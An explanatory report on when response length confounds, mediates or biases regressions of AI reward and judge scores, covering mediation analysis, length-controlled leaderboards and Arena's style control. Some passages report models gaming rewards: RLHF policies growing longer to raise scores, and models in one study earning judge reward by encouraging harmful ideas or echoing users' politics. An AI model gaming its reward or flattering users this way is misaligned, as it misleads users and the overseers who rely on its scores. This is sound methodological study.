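# Response length as a confounder or a mediator in regressions of AI reward scores

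## Reward scores, response length and what it means to control for length

Reward scores are numerical ratings of the quality of machine-written text. Developers use them to train language models, choose the best of several candidate answers and rank systems. Longer answers have often received higher scores, so analysts studying what affects the scores usually control for response length. Doing so can correct an estimate or distort it, depending on why the longer answers are longer.

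Two kinds of system produce the scores. A reward model, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines it, is typically a language model that outputs a single score for a response instead of text. A judge is an ordinary language model that reads a user's question and one or more answers, then follows written instructions to write a grade or name a winner. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chat assistants. In them, the judge is told to consider depth and level of detail and, a few sentences later, to disregard length. These instructions conflict when adding detail makes an answer longer.

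In this report, R is the reward score, which can be a number or a judgment of which of two answers is better. L is response length, which researchers count in words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A is an attribute whose effect on R someone wants to estimate, such as the amount of detail or the number of caveats. Q is quality, which R is supposed to measure and which usually nobody has measured directly.

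### From preferences to scores

Most reward models learn from pairs. Annotators, or a model standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to a numerical scale. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P over the pairs, where P is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

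The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change any predicted preference. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. In practice, the offset between prompts seems to carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted from each score the average score of reference answers to the same prompt, which does not change the ranking of answers within a prompt, and then kept the top 30% of answers from the whole pool. The average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But pairwise training does not guarantee that the offset is informative, so a within-prompt comparison, which compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, is safer.

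The features that affect reward scores matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The trained model will therefore tend to produce more of any feature that raises R, whether or not that feature also raises Q. Leaderboards that rely on judges have a similar weakness, since a wordy system can rank higher without being more useful.

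### How strongly length and reward go together

The best-known evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings (long-form question answering in WebGPT, technical questions in Stack, and dialogue with machine-generated preferences in RLCD). Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 in WebGPT, 0.55 in Stack and 0.67 in RLCD. They then sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within bins. This within-bin rise was only 2% of the total gain in WebGPT, compared with 53% in Stack and 27% in RLCD. Training on a reward based only on closeness to a target length did about as well as training on the learned reward. Simulated annotators preferred answers from the model trained on the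 length-only reward to the starting model's 56% of the time in WebGPT and 64% in RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned reward.

Singhal and colleagues granted that length may be legitimate to optimise, because longer answers may be more informative. Their binning cannot settle this, because answers in one bin have nearly the same length. An improvement that takes another hundred words to state falls in a different bin and counts as a length effect, just as padding would.

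Those were 2023 models, and there is no longer a single pattern. In the *PIKA* (2025) data, which cover 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, the correlation was 0.31, and the longest candidate won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. This correlation pools all prompts, so it is not strictly comparable with the within-prompt figures above. Among judges, even the direction varies. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was truncated, and therefore less complete, all five judges picked the longer one at least 88%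 of the time. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bias After Another* that several newer reward models penalise wordy answers.

People also have preferences about length, which makes it harder to say when an AI judge's preference for longer responses is a bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, uses human choices as the baseline. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses by 11.3 points more than the human raters did, and Phi-4-mini by 2.0 points less. When judging relevance in Hindi, the human raters chose the longer response 85.6% of the time.

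### What a regression coefficient measures

A correlation between L and R leaves open what in the text is responsible, since longer answers also tend to contain more examples, lists and caveats. The usual tool for separating these is multiple regression, in its simplest form

R = a + b·A + c·L + error,

where the software chooses a, b and c to make the squared errors as small as possible. The coefficient b is the change in score that goes with one more unit of the attribute, after an adjustment for length.

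Adjusting for length is equivalent to regressing R on L and A on L, then regressing the score residuals on the attribute residuals. The slope of that last regression is exactly b. The residuals are the parts of the score and the attribute that a straight line in length does not predict, so b depends only on the variation in the attribute that remains after this linear prediction is removed. Hoaglin (2016), in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, recommends "adjusting for" over "controlling for" because in observational data nobody held anything constant.

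When all three variables have a standard deviation of one, the result depends only on their correlations:

b = [corr(A,R) − corr(A,L) × corr(L,R)] / [1 − corr(A,L)²].

In an invented example, detail correlates 0.5 with the score and 0.7 with length, and length correlates 0.6 with the score. The standardized coefficient on detail is 0.5 without controlling for length and (0.5 − 0.42) / 0.51, or about 0.16, with the control. The control removes about two thirds of the apparent effect, but we can't tell from the formula whether that part was spurious.

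A predictor's coefficient can change sign depending on which other predictors are in the regression. Suppose a score equals 2 points per word of caveats plus 5 points per word of everything else. If total length replaces "everything else" as the second predictor, the same score equals −3 points per word of caveats plus 5 points per word of total length. (Hoaglin gives the algebra: 2x + 5t = −3x + 5(x + t), where x is the number of words of caveats and t is the number of other words.) Adding ten words of caveats raises this score by 20 points, while replacing ten words of other text with caveats lowers it by 30. An analyst who reports only that "caveats lower the score, controlling for length" is describing the effect of replacing other text with caveats, but most readers will think it is the effect of adding them.

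Giving each prompt its own intercept, in place of the shared a, makes the regression a within-prompt comparison. Anything that all the answers to a prompt have in common then drops out, including the arbitrary offset in a reward model's scores. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, fitted such a model to 29,347 ratings from conversations in which up to four language models had answered the same opening prompt. These are human ratings, not reward scores, but reward models are trained on ratings of this sort. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of word count was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100, the strongest association among twelve text features. The association for lists and headings was 1.93 points.

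In a separate analysis, Chen and colleagues found that raters also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. The longer responses may have contained more information, or the raters may have assumed so because of their length.

### A reward score taken apart

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) apply the whole procedure to a reward used in training. They trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. The models talked to users about personal problems (Therapy Talk), advised users who were considering something harmful (Action Advice) or discussed politics (Political Q&A). A judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning they wanted encouragement for a bad idea or agreement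 with their politics, and rewarded responses that gave it.

Eshuijs and colleagues wanted to know how much of the reward from gameable users came from harmful behaviour. A second judge had already scored each response for harmful exploitation, meaning how far it encouraged the user's behaviour or echoed the user's ideology. They regressed the reward on this harm score, and then on the harm score together with nine features of the text:

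- phrases of caution, phrases of refusal and contrastive words such as "however", each per 100 words
- sentences that refer the user to a professional
- question marks, and questions opening with a word such as "what" or "how" (per 100 words)
- the sentiment of the first two sentences
- whether the response uses lists, headings or bold type
- response length in tokens, leaving out punctuation

They ran the regression separately for each setting, on 15,636 responses in all.

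| Setting | Responses | Variance in reward explained by the harm score alone | With the nine text features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Advice | 5,080 | 29.1% | 47.7% |
| Therapy Talk | 5,528 | 5.4% | 24.1% |
| Political Q&A | 5,028 | 65.2% | 69.8% |

In Political Q&A, the harm score accounts for most of what the regression explains. The text features add about 19 percentage points in each of the two advice settings. Cautious phrases went with lower reward in all three settings, and asking the user questions went with higher reward in both advice settings. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the coefficients describe only what earned reward among the responses their models wrote, and that the judge might weigh the features differently over a wider range of text.

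The stated reason for including length was to guard against length bias. All nine features jointly explain the extra variance, so the table does not show how much of it is due to length. Controlling for length also affects the other features differently. Phrases of caution are measured per 100 words, a rate that need not rise as a response gets longer. Question marks and referrals are raw counts, which can easily rise with length, so their adjusted coefficients are closer to the swapping question of what happens when a response of a given length contains one more question and less of something else. The regressions also pool all the prompts in a setting, so a prompt that draws both long responses and satisfied users contributes to the length coefficient even if length made no difference for any single response.

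Controlling for length can still be correct, depending on how the variables affect one another. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* notes that researchers rarely justify the controls in their published regressions, and that the wrong control can leave an estimate more biased than using no control.

### Three small causal diagrams

A causal diagram can set out that defence. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another records the assumption that the first variable affects the second. A missing arrow records the assumption that there is no direct effect. The arrows may not form a loop, so the diagram is called a directed acyclic graph. *The role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression* stresses that a variable's role depends on its place in the diagram, not on its statistical behaviour. Length can have the same correlations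 with A and R in diagrams that place it differently.

Suppose some users ask for two sentences and others for an essay. The request fixes the length, an essay has room for lists, and the judge gives long text higher scores. The picture is

lists ← length → score.

Length is a confounder here because it is a common cause of lists and scores. The two rise together even if lists have no effect on the score. The textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* calls the route through the common cause a backdoor path. Adjusting for length closes this path, and the coefficient on lists moves toward their true effect on the score.

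Now suppose that a writer adds a worked example to an answer. The example makes the answer longer, and the longer answer scores higher:

worked example → length → score,

perhaps with a further arrow straight from the example to the score. Length is now a mediator, a step on the way from cause to outcome. Adjusting for it shuts off one of the routes by which the example earned its score. For someone who wanted the whole effect of adding the example, length is what methodologists call a bad control, one that drives a wedge between the coefficient and the effect it should represent, in the terms of *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*.

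The last picture has two arrows meeting at length:

detail → length ← repetition.

Response length is a collider, meaning a variable with two or more causes, because detail and repetition both add to it. Suppose the two are unrelated across answers in general. Among 300-word answers made up only of detail and repetition, one with 250 words of detail has 50 words of repetition, and one with 100 words of detail has 200, so at a fixed length, more detail means less repetition. If the judge marks repetition down and a regression that controls for length has no measure of repetition, the coefficient on detail will include some of the benefit of repeating less. *Controls*, a chapter of an online data-analysis guide, explains that adjusting for a collider can create an association between two variables where none existed. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* groups colliders with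 mediators as variables that analysts should not control for.

Real answers seldom fit only one of these descriptions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to clinical cases. The median answer from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from 505.5 to 1,904.5 characters, and scores rose with length for both models. A longer answer has more chances to meet a grading criterion, and the request for detail changed content as well as length, so the paper interprets the slope of score on length as the combined effect of the two. It reports length-adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) likewise notes that more informative answers are usually longer, and it measures judges' preference for informativeness separately from their preference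 for length. An ordinary regression of reward scores includes length but usually not informativeness, so when an answer is longer because it says more, controlling for length may also remove some of the effect of what it says.

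## Which effect is being estimated, and what holding length fixed could mean

Whether length is a confounder or a mediator depends on the cause and the outcome being studied, so we can't classify it until we choose the cause. People who run regressions on reward scores usually want to estimate the effect of an attribute of the answer, its length, or the model that wrote it.

### Three questions about one set of scores

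When the cause is an attribute such as a worked example, length is a confounder if the prompt set it beforehand and a mediator if writing the example made the answer longer. Quality can also be either. A writer who knows the subject may give more correct answers and more examples, in which case correctness is a confounder. But an example can also make an explanation more complete. Completeness is then a mediator, and the score should probably reflect it.

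If the question is whether a judge favours long answers, length is the cause being studied, and quality could be a confounder or a mediator. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates confounding by a hidden variable, user engagement, which raises both the quality of the content and the length of the response. The reward model has an exact measurement of length but only a noisy one of quality, so it attributes some of the effect of quality to length, and padding then increases the reward. A causal estimator puts the weight on length near zero, which is correct here because the simulation sets the effect of length on preference to zero. In real answers, extra words can add facts that improve quality. Quality is then a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect of length.

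A leaderboard estimates a different effect, which is how the score changes when one model answers instead of another. Here length is a consequence of the choice of model. Confounding can still arise if an application sends requests for essays to one model and quick factual questions to another, but giving both models the same prompts removes it. The remaining difference in length comes from the models and may be padding, thoroughness or both. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that estimates how a judge would choose if the competing answers were equally long, therefore adjusts for a mediator.

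A single regression can produce coefficients for the attribute, length and the identity of the model, but an adjustment that is appropriate for estimating one of these effects may bias the estimate of another.

### Four effects of the same attribute

Potential-outcome notation makes these differences exact. Let A = 1 stand for an answer with a worked example and A = 0 for the answer without it. L(a) is the length the answer would have with the attribute set to a, and R(a, l) is the score it would get with the attribute set to a and the length set to l. E denotes an average over answers. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, and VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, give the definitions, which in this notation are:

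- Total effect: E[R(1, L(1)) − R(0, L(0))]. The writer adds the example and lets the length follow.
- Controlled direct effect at length l: E[R(1, l) − R(0, l)]. The writer adds the example, and every answer has length l both before and after.
- Natural direct effect: E[R(1, L(0)) − R(0, L(0))]. The writer adds the example but keeps each answer at the length it would have had without one.
- Natural indirect effect: E[R(1, L(1)) − R(1, L(0))]. The example stays in, and only the length changes, from what it would have been without the example to what it is with it.

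Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive, because someone prescribes a level for everybody, and the natural effect descriptive, because each case keeps its own level. One can be zero when the other is not. Pearl imagines a drug that helps a patient only when aspirin is present, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because without the drug this patient takes no aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is prescribed.

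In the simplest case both relationships are straight lines:

R = θ₀ + θ₁A + θ₂L + error

L = β₀ + β₁A + error.

The controlled and natural direct effects are then both θ₁, the indirect effect is β₁θ₂, and the total effect is θ₁ + β₁θ₂. Suppose an example adds 60 words to an answer, each word adds 0.01 points to the score, and the example itself adds 0.5 points when length is held fixed. The total effect is 0.5 + 60 × 0.01 = 1.1 points. A regression that omits length estimates this total effect, while one that includes length estimates the direct effect of 0.5 points.

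The controlled and natural direct effects can differ when an example adds less to the score in a long answer than in a short one. If the direct effect is 0.5 − 0.002 × l points at a length of l words, and answers without an example have 100 words, the controlled direct effect is +0.3 points at 100 words and −0.3 at 400. The natural direct effect is 0.3, the natural indirect effect is 0.48 and the total is 0.78. Pearl defines the indirect effect with the attribute absent, which gives 0.60 here, so the direct and indirect effects sum to 0.90, more than the total. VanderWeele's version, used in the list above, defines it with the attribute present, so the two effects always sum to the total.

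In ordinary least squares, adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient on the attribute A by exactly β₁θ₂, so subtracting one coefficient from the other gives the indirect effect. But judges often return a winner instead of a number, and analysts then use logistic regression. VanderWeele warns that this subtraction fails for logistic regression unless the outcome is rare (10% is a common cutoff), and wins between well-matched models are not rare. Adding any predictor of the outcome to a logistic regression tends to make the other coefficients larger, even when the predictor is not a confounder, so the coefficient on A might hardly change when length is added, even if much of A's effect runs through length.

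### What each effect requires

Estimating the total effect requires accounting for every common cause of the attribute and the score. Estimating the controlled direct effect also requires accounting for every common cause of length and the score. Estimating the natural effects requires both of these, and also that no common cause of the attribute and length is left unaccounted for and that the attribute does not affect any common cause of length and the score.

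Randomising the attribute prevents confounding of the total effect but not of the direct effects, because length is not randomised. VanderWeele gives the example of a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients who received therapy had fewer depressive symptoms at three months but also used more antidepressants, so the drugs might have explained the benefit. In a regression of symptoms on therapy and antidepressant use, antidepressants appeared to make depression worse, almost certainly because the patients who took them were already in harder circumstances. Question difficulty could confound the effect of length in the same way, if harder questions draw answers that are both longer and more often wrong.

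The last requirement is the hardest to meet with text. A worked example makes an answer more complete, and the added material increases both length and score. Completeness is then a common cause of length and score that the example itself affects. According to VanderWeele, the natural effects then generally cannot be identified, even with data on every variable, without strong further assumptions such as linearity and the absence of certain interactions. The controlled direct effect can still be estimated, but ordinary regression is no longer enough.

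Pearl explains that measuring a natural direct effect would mean testing the same people with and without treatment, which is seldom feasible. This is easier with text, because a writer can produce an answer with and without the example and have a judge score both, as rewriting studies do. But it is hard to specify the text whose score would be R(1, L(0)), since it has to contain the example and yet be no longer than the answer without it. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) makes the general point that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only once it is clear how someone could carry out the interventions in practice.

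### The same answer at another length

A model might answer the question "Does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" with these 25 words: "Yes. Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature. Pasta therefore takes longer to cook. So yes, the boiling point drops." Here are four ways to change the answer's length by six words.

| Edit | Sentence | New length | Information |
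|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Adds "That is a really great question." | 31 words | Same |
| Elaborating | Adds "At 3,000 metres, it's about 90°C." | 31 words | One more fact |
| Cutting repetition | Removes "So yes, the boiling point drops." | 19 words | Same |
| Dropping a point | Removes "Pasta therefore takes longer to cook." | 19 words | One fact fewer |

A judge that scores only information would not change its score for padding or for the cut repetition, but would raise it for the elaboration and lower it for the missing point. Adding six words could therefore leave the score unchanged or raise it, depending on whether they are padding or elaboration. In Soumik's experiment, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also responded to the kind of edit, slightly disfavoring expanded answers and strongly disfavoring truncated ones.

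Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) use the example of surgery, whose result depends on which surgeon operates, in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. They write the outcome as a function of both the treatment and its version. For length, this would be R(l, k), the score at length l reached by edit k. "The score at length l" has a single meaning only if R(l, k) is the same for every k. In the table, R(31, padding) and R(31, elaborating) will differ for any judge that rewards facts.

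VanderWeele and Hernan show that an estimate can still be meaningful when a treatment has several versions. If the analyst has dealt with confounding, the usual estimate is the average effect of the versions, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose six words of padding lower a judge's score by 0.1 points and six words of elaboration raise it by 0.5. In a collection where 80% of the added length is elaboration and the rest is padding, six more words appear to raise the score by 0.38 points. Where only 20% is elaboration, they appear to raise it by 0.02. The judge is the same in both, so a length coefficient from one set of models may not carry over to models that pad and elaborate in different proportions.

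In surgery, the decision to operate comes before the choice of surgeon. With text the order is usually reversed, because a writer produces a particular text and its word count follows from that. VanderWeele and Hernan also discuss cases like this, such as loneliness, where people can arrive at the same score by many routes. Comparing high with low scores then amounts to an imaginary trial that randomly assigns each person one of the routes people actually took to a high or a low score. They add that it is hard to judge whether an analysis has controlled for the right confounders if nobody knows what the underlying treatment is. An analyst who knows only the word counts of a set of answers has much the same problem.

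The ambiguity also affects direct effects, because they require setting the mediator. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a trial of rehabilitation against advice alone, with physical activity as the proposed mediator. The analysis has to assume that every way of bringing a patient to a given level of activity has the same effect on limb function, which the paper considers at best approximately true. Similarly, a writer who adds the sentence about 3,000 metres to the answer above and holds the length at 25 words must cut six words. Cutting the repetition gives the reader an extra fact without losing any, while cutting the pasta replaces one fact with another. Both results are "the answer with the figure, at the same length", so R(1, 25) could be either score.

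### Attributes that have no short version

Holding length fixed also requires comparable answers at that length. A controlled direct effect, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes, presupposes a well-defined outcome for every combination of the two variables. A twelve-row table in a ten-word answer has no score because there is no such answer. In data, the corresponding condition is overlap. At every length in the comparison, some answers must have the attribute and some must lack it:

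0 < P(A = 1 | L = l) < 1.

If every answer with a table has at least 300 words and every answer without one has fewer than 200, the data contain no two answers of the same length that differ in whether they have a table. A regression that is linear in length still produces a coefficient on tables, but only by assuming that an extra word changes the reward score by the same amount at 150 words as at 400. If the relationship isn't linear over that range, the coefficient on tables includes the resulting error.

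Social scientists who study political messages have worked on closely related problems. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a feature such as negativity a latent treatment, because a researcher can change it only by changing the text, which may also change other features. Randomly assigning texts to readers does not remove this problem. In one of their invented examples, negative advertisements lower election turnout by 8 percentage points. Comparing readers randomly assigned to negative and other advertisements gives an estimate of 10.7 points, because the advertisements also differ in how often they focus on policy, which affects turnout too. Of the 29 survey experiments they reviewed from two political science journals, 66% were open to this kind of confounding, and 97% used only one text per condition.

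Fong and Grimmer also require overlap between the feature under study and the other features that matter. If another feature occurs only alongside the one under study, the analyst can either measure it and adjust for it or make it part of the treatment. The second option is more natural for a table that always adds length. The treatment becomes "a table, at the length a table needs", and the analyst asks about its total effect. Fong and Grimmer also advise against adjusting for consequences of the treatment, such as the tone of a negative advertisement, which is part of what makes it negative.

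Adjusting for everything in a text fails when the text itself determines the attribute being studied, as Gui and Veitch (2022) explain in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. Their example is the effect of an email's politeness or rudeness on how soon a reply comes. The full text determines whether the email is polite, so once an analyst conditions on it, the probability of politeness is either 0 or 1, and there are no polite and rude emails with the same text to compare. They solve the problem by dividing the text into three parts: one that depends only on the attribute, one that depends only on other things such as the topic, and one that depends on both together. Their estimand is a controlled direct effect that holds the last two parts fixed and lets the first vary.

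Nobody observes these parts directly, so Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict each text's outcome with the attribute and without it. They prove that adjusting for these two predictions is enough if the causal diagram is right, readers perceive the attribute that the writer intended, and there is overlap given the parts of the text that stay fixed. A second model estimates the probability of the attribute from the two predictions, and a standard estimator combines the results. In their tests, the simpler method, which uses only the outcome predictions, had a sizeable bias, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true value.

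Gui and Veitch's division of the text suggests why word count is a poor control. The words needed to make a table belong with the attribute, so an analyst estimating the effect of tables should let them vary. Words that are there because the user asked a broad question belong with the topic, and the analyst should hold them fixed. A regression with a single term for total length has to treat both kinds alike. If tables occur only in answers to broad questions, overlap really is missing, and no method can make the comparison valid. An analyst using Gui and Veitch's method can at least detect this, because the estimated probabilities will be close to 0 or 1.

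### When a length effect is a bias

A well-defined effect of length is not necessarily a bias. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of software that predicts translation quality, defines length bias as the average predicted quality of translations of a given length minus their true quality. Human assessors determine true quality by following written guidelines, and the study compares only items constructed to have the same true quality, so an unbiased system would give them all the same score. This definition works because the guidelines already define a good translation. The source text also limits how much there is to say in a translation, while answers to open questions usually have no such limit.

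Work on reward models tends to be less explicit about the standard. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as a tendency to give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are, and measures it by the number of characters. Helpful and unhelpful additions both raise the character count, so the measure fits the description only if the extra characters do not help.

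*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports the effects of two corrections applied by Bu and colleagues, one that balanced the training data by length and one that separated a length component from the rest of the reward. Both weakened the correlation between length and reward. They also made the reward models worse at predicting human preferences overall, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. If the annotators' preferences are the standard, the corrections removed something people valued, but if the annotators mistook length for substance, some of those failures are improvements. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a study of rubric-based training in which criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. Within a prompt, longer responses satisfied more of these criteria, so the rubric usually rewarded length,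 perhaps without its writer intending it.

Pearl's hiring example shows where such a standard can come from. An applicant's sex might affect a hiring decision directly, or indirectly through qualifications, and the lawsuits Pearl describes concern only the direct path. Under one ruling, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". The choice of path comes from the law and could not come from a regression. No comparable ruling exists for reward scores, so whoever builds or audits them has to decide which readers the scores are meant to serve. Someone who wanted a yes or no about boiling water on a mountain has no use for the temperature at 3,000 metres, but a student writing up an experiment may need it.

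## Length as a confounder: when leaving it out misleads

The case for controlling for length is strongest when something other than the attribute makes answers long. Imagine a language model with a wordy habit, which shows up both as long answers and as frequent lists. If a judge gives extra credit for length, this model's answers will score well, so answers with lists will tend to have high scores even if the judge ignores lists. The causal diagram is

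lists ← wordy habit → length → score.

The habit, not length, is the common cause here. But length lies on the only path between lists and the score, so holding it fixed still blocks that path. A type of prompt or an instruction can also be the common cause. For example, a request for a thorough overview or a standing instruction to be detailed tends to produce both lists and long answers.

Without controlling for length, an analyst would conclude that the judge gives responses higher scores because they contain lists. A developer might then retrain the judge to remove this effect, even though lists had no effect of their own, and the judge would still score longer responses too highly.

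### The omitted-variable bias formula

Suppose the score really follows R = a + b·A + c·L + error, where the error is unrelated to the attribute and to length, and an analyst leaves length out. Let d be the slope from a regression of L on A, meaning the extra length that goes with one more unit of the attribute. The coefficient on the attribute will then be, on average,

b + c × d.

The second term, c × d, is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if length has no effect on the score or if length is unrelated to the attribute. When all variables have a standard deviation of one, d is the correlation between the attribute and length.

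If a judge ignores lists, so that R = 0.4L + noise, and lists correlate 0.5 with length in a set of answers, the regression without length gives lists a coefficient of 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Including length gives the correct coefficient, (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0, by the formula for a standardized coefficient from the first section. Collecting more answers would not correct the first regression, because its estimate would only get closer to 0.2.

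The bias can also be negative. If the judge penalised long answers, with c = −0.4, lists would appear to lower the score by 0.2. Some newer reward models do penalise wordiness, so an analyst can't assume that leaving length out biases the attribute's estimated effect upward.

The product c × d is the same quantity as β₁θ₂, the indirect effect in the previous section. In this example it is a bias because the habit, not the lists, makes the answers longer.

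Real votes show a pattern similar to the lists example. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. When lists were the only text feature in the regression, one standard deviation more list items was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. With four other kinds of formatting included, the figure was 6.6%. With length and several measures of language also included, on a slightly smaller set of votes, it was 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. The formula is not exact for logistic regressions like these, but the estimate shrinks as it predicts.

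The same concern applies to AI judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) describes a way to use regressions to find which features of a response are associated with a judge's preference. Because many features correlate with length, every regression includes the difference in word count. Otherwise, almost any feature common in long answers could look like something the judge prefers.

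### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The best-known use of the length control is on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena collects human votes, not reward scores, but the length control has spread to tests that use AI judges.

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, but with one strength β for each language model instead of a score for each answer. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms for style:

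P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The z's measure how the two answers differ in length in tokens and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the measure is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which the software then standardizes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The regression estimates the β's and γ's together, and the leaderboard ranks models by the new β's.

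LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, another copy of the same post, includes the coefficients from three versions of the regression:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Li and colleagues concluded that length was the dominant style factor. Its coefficient of 0.249 means that, between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer on this measure has about a 56% chance of winning. Adding length to the regression cut the coefficient on lists by almost three quarters, while adding the formatting features hardly changed the coefficient on length.

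The control changed the overall ranking considerably for some models:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On the leaderboard for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Length has by far the largest coefficient, yet controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length alone did. A model's shift depends on both the coefficients and how unusual its style is. The formatting coefficients also absorb some of the effect of length when length is left out.

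Style control began as an option, but it has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*). The company has also published the code behind its rankings, including the style-controlled ones (LMArena, *arena rank*). In August 2025, however, the leaderboard for models with web search went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because style had different effects there (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*).

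In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the regression for some leaderboards, to deal with votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. One corrects for an advantage to the answer on the left of the screen, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier messages. These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, because neither the side of the screen nor the author of the earlier messages is a property of the answer.

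Arena has also extended style control to emotional tone. Its "sentiment control" counts emojis and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort responses by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Adding these features moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the ranking and Claude 3.7 up. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

Tone is hard to separate from substance. For example, very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena's likely explanation is that some users ask for harshness, with prompts such as "Roast me", and prefer the model that complies. Adjusting for tone on those prompts removes some of the credit for following the request.

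### Can length confound a model's rating?

Several evaluations describe length as a confounder. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) lists response length, formatting and loading time as "confounding factors" in its ranking of chat models. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their competitor won 20% of comparisons, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' votes, calls a similar regression "confounder analysis" and includes the presence of citations among its style features. But a clinician may prefer an answer with citations because it can be checked.

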